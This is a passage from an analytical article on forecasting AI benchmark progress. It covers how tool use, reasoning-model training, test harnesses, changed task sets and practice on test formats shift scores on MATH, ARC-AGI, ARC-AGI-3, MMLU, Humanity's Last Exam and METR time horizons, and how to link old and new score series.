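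Dan H argued that code changes what a contest problem tests. Suppose a problem asks for the last two digits of 7²⁰²³. A contestant has to notice that the last two digits of the powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four: 07, 49, 43, 01. Since 2023 is three more than a multiple of four, the answer is 43. A one-line script can calculate the whole 1,710-digit number, so its user doesn't need to find the pattern. On the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a script can often try all thousand possibilities. Dan H added that the human results on MATH came from people working without calculators. He had no objection to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams its questions come from allow them.

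The results by subject fit this argument fairly well. Compared with GPT-4's written steps, GPT-4 Code Interpreter gained 27.6 points in number theory, where a computer can easily test many cases, and 16.9 in geometry. But the model may have relied more on algebra software than on trying every possibility. About 42% of its solutions used SymPy, a Python library that manipulates formulas and solves equations. Only 0.3% used a standard library for listing combinations, although a simple search needs no library. In either case, the software did work that contestants were meant to do themselves.

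Others in the discussion thought that tool use should count, since AI systems will have tools in practice. One noted that a model could in principle develop an internal calculator through learning. Dan H answered that exams for people also ban certain tools but allow mental arithmetic.

Barnett later looked through the dataset and estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods. If so, the ban preserves a test of cleverness in only a small part of the benchmark. The ban still makes sense for comparing models with human contestants, but a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do for users should assume they can use tools.

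The choice determines whether there was a break in the trend. Without code, the record on MATH rose from 50.3% in June 2022 to 69.6% a year later, when OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 further on mathematics and used voting. A straight line through these two scores on the logit scale gives about 72% for August 2023 and does not reach 84.3% until about July 2024. A forecaster who counted code would have seen a jump nearly a year ahead of the trend, while one who applied the ban would have had no new data point at all. (With only two points, the trend is very weak.)

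Scores without tools soon caught up. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on MATH in September 2024 without running code, and Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%. After that, tools could raise MATH scores by at most about 5 points.

### Scores with and without tools in 2026

AI companies now often publish both kinds of score. Tools can still make a difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The scores below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents, as compiled by R&D World (2026) and, for Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, by the software company Vellum.

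| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

For Mythos Preview, "tools" included web search and code execution, with up to 3 million tokens of work per question, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, used another model to look for copied answers, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects looking things up as well as calculating, and perhaps the extra tokens.

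Across these models, the gap between scores with and without tools has narrowed. The scores are too far below 100% for a ceiling effect to explain this. Tools eliminated a net 18% of the errors GPT-5.5 made without them, but only 10% of Fable 5.1's. GPT-4 Code Interpreter made 48% fewer errors on MATH than GPT-4, though that was a different benchmark with different tools. This is weak evidence of a lasting trend, because six of the seven models come from one company, two of those six (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) share the same underlying weights, and better search tools could widen the gap again.

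Whether a new model counts as progress can still depend on whether the scores compared are with or without tools. Without tools, Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview, but with tools it scored 0.2 points lower. The official leaderboard, run by Scale AI, focuses on models without tools, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. A forecaster who tracks the top score on the official leaderboard is therefore following a different series from one who uses the companies' best published scores.

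## More computation per answer and reinforcement learning: OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the company's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. Like Minerva, o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. But Minerva learned from solutions that people had written, whereas OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI also let o3 do far more computation on each puzzle. Models trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought are called reasoning models. OpenAI had released a preview of its first, o1, that September.

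### Learning from answers that a program can check

OpenAI has published little about its training method. A month after the o3 announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek described one with similar results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a general language model and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a simple program checked them. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains.

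The training algorithm then compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for solution i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. The algorithm makes the model more likely to write solution i if Aᵢ is positive, and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. Other terms in the full formula keep each adjustment small.

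Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so A is about 1.7 for each correct solution and −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one solution is correct, its A is nearly 4, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some problems occasionally, which may be one reason why it did not greatly improve earlier, weaker models.

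R1-Zero's reasoning changed during training even though the checker did not grade its quality. Over 10,400 training steps and more than five million solutions, the model's solutions grew longer, and it more often rechecked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to about 65,000 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

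DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge answers to these problems, because it had observed that models learn to exploit such judges' weaknesses. This restricts the method to problems with answers that a program can verify, so its gains should be largest in fields such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports early evidence consistent with this. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks.

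### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation

Test-time compute is the computation that a model does while answering. It increases if the model writes longer reasoning or makes more attempts. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against test-time compute on a logarithmic axis, and the points rose in roughly a straight line:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(C)

C is the computation per problem, and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in C adds. Accuracy rose similarly with the computation OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

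A simple example shows how such a line can arise. Take 100 invented problems in five groups of 20. A single attempt succeeds 10% of the time in the first group, 1% in the second, and so on down to 0.001% in the fifth. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of k attempts does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempts, the expected results are:

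| Attempts per problem | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 15 | 35 | 55 | 75 |

Each tenfold increase in computation lets the model solve one more group of problems. The line is straight only because the problems' difficulty spans many powers of ten, and it has to flatten near 100%. It flattens sooner, as it did for Minerva, when majority voting replaces a perfect checker. The scores of reasoning models also typically level off as they reason for longer, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

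OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME help to separate the effect of voting from that of training:

| | One answer | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting added only 4 points to GPT-4o's score, while o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points when each model gave one answer. Most of the gain therefore came from what o1 does within a single answer. That gain reflects both training and test-time compute, because o1 writes much more before it answers, and GPT-4o had not learned to make good use of that much text. When OpenAI had o1 write 1,000 answers and chose among them with a learned scoring function, accuracy reached 93%.

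A reasoning model therefore has no single score on a benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI contests, pointed this out in September 2024 and now publishes the cost of each result with the score.

### The puzzles and o3's results

The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 under the name ARC, to test whether a person or machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The original set is now ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models receive the grids as rows of numbers, one number for each colour. An invented and very easy puzzle might have these two examples:

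```
1 0 0      0 0 1          4 4 0      0 4 4
0 2 0  ->  0 2 0          0 0 0  ->  0 0 0
0 0 3      3 0 0          0 0 5      5 0 0
```

The first example could come from either mirroring the grid left to right or rotating it a quarter turn clockwise, but the second fits only the mirror rule. Real puzzles are usually larger and have subtler rules, and the solver gets two guesses.

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand, of which 800 are public (Mitchell, 2024, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*). Another 100 form a private set for contest entries, which run without internet access. The last 100 are "semi-private" and are used to test commercial models, whose owners could in principle see the puzzles when the models receive them. An early estimate put average human performance at about 85%, though it was based on some of the easier puzzles.

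ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a slow trend up to that point, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The organisation then tested o3 on the semi-private puzzles at two levels of computation:

| Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Estimated cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | $27 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 87.5% |

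OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize estimated the costs using the price of a later model, o3-pro. Only the cheaper run was within the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard.

Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, roughly the length of a short novel, so the extra computation in the expensive run went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Mitchell believes OpenAI submitted the most common answer. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 added 11.8 points, or about 5.3 for each tenfold increase in computation. Two runs are too few to tell whether the gain was steady or had mostly come by the hundredth attempt. But o3 was already about 70 points ahead of GPT-4o with six attempts, so the extra attempts explain little of the jump.

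Outsiders could only guess what o3 did with so many tokens. Chollet thought it searched through many possible chains of thought, probably with another model to rate them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought it could be just one language model writing one token after another. R1-Zero later showed that this simpler design can produce long reasoning in which the model corrects its own mistakes. Chollet also believed that o3 depended on human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero did not need them, though neither result shows how OpenAI built o3.

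### Which trend did o3 break?

ARC Prize called the result a step change and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. The comparison that makes the jump look enormous, a rise from 0% to 5% in four years, includes only OpenAI's GPT models answering directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also answering directly, did better than GPT-4o, scoring 14% on the semi-private puzzles in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

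Systems that searched for a solution had done much better for years. ARC Prize estimates that a brute-force search without AI can solve at least half of the puzzles. Language models made the search more efficient. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 short programs per puzzle and checked each one against the puzzle's own examples. This system scored 43%, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs, the same pattern that OpenAI later reported for o1.

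The best score in ARC Prize's contest rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, according to ARC Prize (2024). The winners trained language models on large numbers of modified ARC puzzles. Some also trained the model again on each new puzzle's examples before it answered, which is another way to use test-time compute. The best system on the public leaderboard, which uses the same semi-private puzzles that ARC Prize gave to o3, had reached about 53%.

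A third series consists of reasoning models. On the semi-private puzzles, o1-preview scored 18% in September 2024, and the full o1 scored up to 32% in December. Drawing a straight line through two scores from each series gives these forecasts:

| Series | Scores used | Forecast for 20 December 2024 | o3's lead over forecast | Line reaches 75.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models answering directly | 0% (2020), 5% (May 2024) | 6% | 70 points | 2081 |
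| Reasoning models | 18% (September 2024), 32% (December) | 35% | 41 points | August 2025 |
| Contest entries | 33% (June 2024), 55.5% (December) | 57% | 18 points | May 2025 |

A forecast from two points is unreliable, and it also depends on the choice of curve. GPT-3's score of 0% can't be plotted on the logit scale, because the logit of 0% is minus infinity, so a logit line needs an assumed score for GPT-3. The line reaches o3's score in 2031 if GPT-3 would have solved 0.5% of such puzzles, and in 2028 if it would have solved 0.1%. The forecast for December 2024 is below 10% in each case.

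o3's result was above the trend line in all three series, so it would have been a break whichever one a forecaster had followed. But by the contest trend, o3 was about five months early, rather than half a century. Even five months may overstate its lead over existing methods, because according to ARC Prize, a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could already score 81% on the private puzzles.

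o3 did reduce the specialised work needed for a high score. The contest entries were built for ARC puzzles and could do little else, whereas o3 was a general model given a very simple prompt. At the same time, OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems on which the previous best was about 2%. FrontierMath was only weeks old, so there was no past trend to extrapolate.

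The first reasoning model, o1-preview, gave only a weak hint of how well o3 would do on ARC-AGI. In September 2024, it scored just 4 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took more than ten times as long. ARC Prize concluded that systems like o1 would do well on problems where they could reuse familiar patterns of reasoning but would still struggle with those that needed new ones. The scores available at the time supported that view, but ARC Prize itself overturned it three months later.

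### Objections to the result

OpenAI trained the tested version of o3 on about 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. Chollet had designed ARC to require no practice on its puzzles, and Mitchell objected that the leading systems no longer followed this principle. However, the puzzles used for scoring were hidden, and the contest's winners had practised at least as intensively. Practice therefore explains little of o3's lead over the contest entries, but it may explain part of its lead over GPT-4o. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this practice, so the size of that part is unknown.

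Mitchell also questioned whether the score showed abstract reasoning. A system that has learned a concept should recognise it in a changed puzzle or in another kind of task, and a score on one format cannot show this. A later result gives this doubt some support. *Tiny Recursive Model*, a network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). A network that small has no general knowledge to reason with, so a moderately high score does not require any. The forecasts were still wrong, because they were predictions of the score, not of what it shows about reasoning.

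The objection that o3 was too expensive has become less convincing. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle, so o3 was roughly five times as expensive as a person in its cheaper run and 900 times as expensive in its costlier one. Chollet had wanted solvers to use little computation, and o3 did poorly by that standard. But a year later, Claude Opus 4.5 solved over a third of a harder set of puzzles for $2.20 each.

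The difference between the tested and the released o3 matters more for forecasts. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the model it was releasing was not the one ARC Prize had tested. The released o3 scored about 53% on the semi-private puzzles at its medium reasoning setting. Extending the line through the two o1 scores to April gives 54%, though with so few points the close match is probably partly luck. Still, some of the apparent break in December came from comparing an unreleased model, run at considerable expense, with models that anyone could use. Forecasters have to decide in advance whether to count announced scores or only those of released products.

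### ARC-AGI-2 and the results of December 2026

ARC Prize launched a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, and people with no training can solve all of its puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30% on it even with a lot of computation. Scores on the two versions therefore do not form a single series.

By the end of 2025, the results again depended strongly on the type of system:

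| ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025 | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | about $30 |

The company Poetiq raised Gemini's score by 23 points, at nearly 40 times the cost, without retraining the model. Its software has Gemini propose a solution, check it and revise it, and then combines several such runs. More test-time compute could therefore still raise scores considerably, even for a model that already used a lot of it.

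ARC Prize announced the results of its next contest on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%, the target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set for entries within the contest's limit on computing costs. The leaderboard lists that limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, about 42 cents each.

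The contest had only one earlier result on this set, so there was no trend for the 67-point rise in one year to break. Part of the rise in 2026 also came from entrants doing cheaply what had previously been possible only at great expense, rather than from new abilities. A year earlier, Poetiq's system, then the best of any kind, had already reached 54% at about 150 times the cost of that year's contest winner. On the logit scale, 54% is more than a third of the way along the contest's rise from 24% to 91%.

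Familiarity with the format may also have helped. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model referred to the puzzles' colours by their correct names, although the prompt gave the puzzles as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data. The puzzles used for scoring are hidden, but they resemble the public ones closely enough that training on the public ones can prepare a model for them. ARC Prize believes this has raised scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it does not know by how much. It has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with interactive games.

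## When the test procedure changes and the score jumps

A benchmark score depends on the test procedure as well as the model, so a series can jump while the model stays the same. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got three very different scores, without being retrained, on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles. It scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's own harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings that control what the model remembers. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 95.35% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and plan its moves inside that program.

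### How a series of records mixes procedures

Whoever runs a test chooses how many solved examples to put in the prompt, if any, and whether to ask for reasoning or an immediate answer. They decide whether the model answers once or many times, whether it can use tools, how much of its earlier work it can see and how many tokens it can write. They also choose which of the benchmark's questions to use and what counts as correct.

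The record scores on MATH came from different test procedures. The model that set the 2021 record gave one answer per problem without writing out steps. Minerva wrote out its steps and took a majority vote over many answers. The highest score of 2023 also used voting, but the model could run code, which the no-calculator rule forbids. A curve through these scores reflects both better models and more permissive test procedures.

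The mixture tends to make progress look faster. A state-of-the-art series keeps only the highest score, and developers usually publish their highest. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's highest score on each benchmark across all levels of reasoning effort. As researchers invent new ways to run a model, developers can pick the highest score from more options, so it can rise even if the models don't improve.

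Changing the questions can also make the score drop. In August 2025, a small network built for ARC-AGI-3 won a preview contest with 12.58% on three hidden games. When the full benchmark opened in March 2026, the best general model scored 0.51%. Both the games and the type of system had changed, so the drop doesn't show that AI got worse.

### What a model remembers in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the score for a completed level is

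(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a typical successful person took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Because of the square, a model that learns to finish the same levels with 30% fewer actions roughly doubles its score.

On each turn, ARC Prize's harness sends the model the current grid as text and asks for an action. According to the prompt, the model's entire reply will be carried over to the next turn. But reasoning models do most of their thinking privately, before they reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded this private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves,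 so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold only about 42 grids.

OpenAI changed both with two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary instead of deleting them. Together they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move.

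The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. But Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official results. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored only 7.8% on those games and 13.3% on the public ones. The two scores in the comparison therefore came from different harnesses and different sets of games.

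### From 0.51% to 99.9% in six months

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the model company's own features for managing memory, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. The record official scores on the semi-private games from March to September 2026 were:

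| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's common harness | 0.51% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's common harness | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's common harness | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

OpenAI's launch table put the 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, and explained the different harness in a footnote. The technology news site TNW repeated the comparison without the footnote. It later corrected this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

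Forecasters can easily make the same mistake, because ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release and doesn't list the harness. It shows GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column as Sol's 7.78%. Several later models score between 96% and 100%, and Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached its 100% with a provider adapter. A curve fitted to this list would combine scores from before and after the test procedure changed in September.

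Most of Astra's apparent break from the trend came from the change of harness. A straight line through the three earlier records on the logit scale, a weak basis for a trend, gives about 49% for 2 September. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which the line reaches around 20 September, less than three weeks later. With the adapter, at the same level of reasoning effort, it scored 98.6%, which the line does not reach until January 2027.

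### Was the common harness really the same?

This comparison assumes that ARC Prize's procedure stayed the same from March to September, but part of it changed. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize changed the human baseline on 14 April from the second-best person on each level to the median person. It also raised the maximum score per level and updated 15 games. The median person takes more actions than the second-best, so h went up and the same play earned a higher score.

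The new rule can explain only part of the 15-fold rise from March to July. The score depends on the square of h, so for the rule to account for the whole rise, the median person would have needed about four times as many actions as the second-best person. That is unlikely for levels that ordinary people can solve within minutes.

The harness probably worked much the same way in July and September, although its description changed. In the April version of the paper, the harness already carried a model's whole reply forward, so the model could use it for notes. OpenAI's account of the July tests also mentions notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness in September in similar terms, but adds that the notes last throughout the game. In July, notes were deleted along with the oldest messages. If ARC Prize had stopped deleting notes by September, Astra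 would have had an advantage that Sol lacked. The changelog doesn't mention such a change, but it covers the game software rather than the testing code. The testing code is public, so its revision history could settle the question.

Spending may also have differed. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

### How much came from the model

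We need both models' scores with both harnesses to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Three of these four scores are official. The fourth is an estimate that Sol would score roughly 30% with the new settings. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quotes it from OpenAI's launch material.

| Semi-private games | Common harness | OpenAI's settings | Gain from settings |
|---|---|---|---|
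| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% | 22 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| Gain from model | 55 points | 69 points | |

The estimate of 30% is plausible. Sol's score on the public games rose by 25 points, or by a factor of 2.9. Applying the same increase to 7.8% gives 33% if one adds the points and 22% if one multiplies.

The score rose about 91 points, from 7.8% to 98.6%. The new model accounts for 55 of those points if it changes first and 69 if the harness changes first, or roughly three-fifths to three-quarters of the rise. The harness accounts for the rest. The split depends on the order because the two changes reinforce each other, so no single split is correct.

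ARC Prize also tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness. It made almost no difference with the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, according to TNW. A model that loses its earlier conclusions has to reach them again on every turn, so extra reasoning can partly make up for poor memory. More reasoning also lowered the cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

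The result without reasoning suggests that retained reasoning was not the only setting that mattered, since the model then had little private reasoning to retain. Compaction, or some other difference between the two harnesses, probably caused much of the increase.

### The case for a common harness, and against it

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a general system copes with a problem nobody prepared it for, but a harness can contain its designers' own solution. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built using three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The designers' ideas had solved one kind of game and not the other, so the higher score was little evidence of how the model would handle a new one. ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short prompt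 and no tools.

OpenAI objects that the same harness doesn't treat all models equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. A harness that discards this reasoning tests them in a condition that few users will encounter. It also hurts models more if they do most of their thinking in private. The settings are ordinary features that any customer can use, and OpenAI says they do not target ARC-AGI-3.

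Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less equal, but he considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. People also disputed whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, Opus 5's lead over Sol in July was also partly due to a difference in procedure.

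ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result and reports them separately. The adapter scores are better for forecasting what customers will be able to do. The Standard scores are better for measuring how quickly the models themselves improve, as long as the harness stays fixed. This distinction may not last. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their models, as happened with chain of thought, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of o1.

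### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

A change of procedure can also reverse the order of two models. In December 2023 Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 score came from five-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains five solved questions and the model answers immediately. For Gemini, Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question and used the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise Google used the model's most probable answer.

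Google's technical report on Gemini (2023) gives results for both models under both procedures:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-shot, immediate answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Switching from the older procedure to the newer one turned a 2.7-point lead for GPT-4 into an equal lead for Gemini. The headline comparison made Gemini's lead look about a point larger than it was when both models were tested under the newer procedure. The effect on the trend is more serious for a forecaster, because Gemini would not have set a record in a series of five-shot scores.

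### A new set of tasks at METR

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its measure of how long a task AI models can complete. The revision changed the questions rather than how models answer them. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones. METR had originally reported that time horizons doubled every 7 months. On the new version, they doubled about every 4 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and every 3 months for those released in 2025 alone.

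The faster rate could come from the change in tasks, the change in period, or both. Costa's comparison of the two versions, which gave a slope of 1.206 on the logarithmic scale, helps separate these effects. If that slope also holds for older models, a doubling time of 7 months on the old tasks becomes 7/1.206, or about 5.8 months, on the new ones.

The post summarises the recent rate as one doubling every 3.5 months, twice the original rate. On a logarithmic scale, the new tasks account for about a quarter of that change (ln 1.206 / ln 2 = 0.27), though Costa's confidence interval allows a share anywhere from 3% to nearly half. The rest of the change comes from looking only at recent models, which did improve faster.

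The choice of tasks matters most for the strongest models. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, then estimates its time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, that length is at or beyond the longest ones, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. Adding long tasks therefore makes the estimates for recent models more reliable, but it can also change the slope of the trend.

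### Practising for the test

Developers can also raise scores by preparing models for a type of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt distinguish this from training on leaked test questions. For example, a developer who trains a model on many multiple-choice questions isn't cheating, but the model will do better on MMLU than an equally capable model that has rarely seen the format.

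"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared more than 50 language models. For the same amount of training computation, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional set of similar questions, and the newer models no longer had a clear advantage. Most of their apparent improvement in efficiency had therefore come from training on questions like those in the tests.

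On a chart, this looks like a level shift. It differs from a change of harness because the model itself has changed, and the practice may be useful to people who need that kind of task done. But the gain may not carry over to other tasks, and it is mostly a one-time gain. Once every developer has adopted the practice, the old rate of progress is a better guide to future scores than the jump.

Practice can also raise scores on benchmarks whose questions are secret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of puzzles. ARC Prize designed the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones so that this would be harder. Still, some of the 55 to 69 points credited to Astra above could come from practice on similar games.

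### Joining the old series to the new one

When a procedure changes, the best remedy is to test at least one model both ways. The difference between its two scores is an estimate of the effect of the procedure, and the forecaster can remove it from later scores. On the logit scale, which keeps corrected scores between 0 and 100%, the correction is

d = logit(new score) − logit(old score)

For Sol on the public games, d = logit(0.383) − logit(0.133) = −0.48 + 1.87, or about 1.40. Suppose the next model scores 60% with OpenAI's settings and nobody tests it with the common harness. The logit of 60% is 0.41. Subtracting 1.40 gives −0.99, the logit of 27%. The old series should continue from 13.3% to 27%, instead of jumping to 60%.

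This assumes that the new procedure raises every model's logit by the same amount, but it raised Astra's by much more than predicted. Adding 1.40 to the logit of Astra's 62.7% predicts a score of 87% with the adapter, but Astra scored 98.6%. With Astra as the linking model, d is 3.74, which would put Sol at 78%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 30%. On MMLU, the correction for using 32 chains of thought is 0.9 points if calculated from GPT-4's scores and 6.3 if calculated from Gemini Ultra's.

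A procedure often helps stronger models more because it builds on abilities they already have. A model gains little from remembering its earlier reasoning about the game if that reasoning was wrong. Voting likewise helped PaLM far more than the much weaker UL2. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the recent models that scored higher without tools gained less from using them.

With several linking models, a forecaster can estimate this effect by fitting

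logit(new score) = a + b × logit(old score)

If b is 1, the new procedure shifts every model's score by the same amount. If b is greater than 1, it spreads the models further apart, and the uncorrected series will show faster progress after the change. Costa's 1.206 for METR is the same kind of slope, on a logarithmic scale. For Sol and Astra, b is about 1.7. That value is based on two models, one of which has an estimated score, and on a result so close to 100% that a few levels could change b considerably.

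The linking models should therefore cover the range of ability needed for the forecast, and none should score close to 0% or 100% under either procedure. By September 2026, this was no longer possible at the top of the range on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored at least 98% with the adapter at every level of effort in the table, although its scores with the Standard harness ranged from 38.6% to 62.7%. No correction can recover differences between models that all score close to 100%, so forecasters have to keep testing new models with the old harness to continue the old series.

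## Telling a break from an S-shaped curve or a choice of axis

A score can also jump when the test procedure has stayed the same and the models are improving no faster than before. Take an invented series in which ability rises by 2.6 logits every year:

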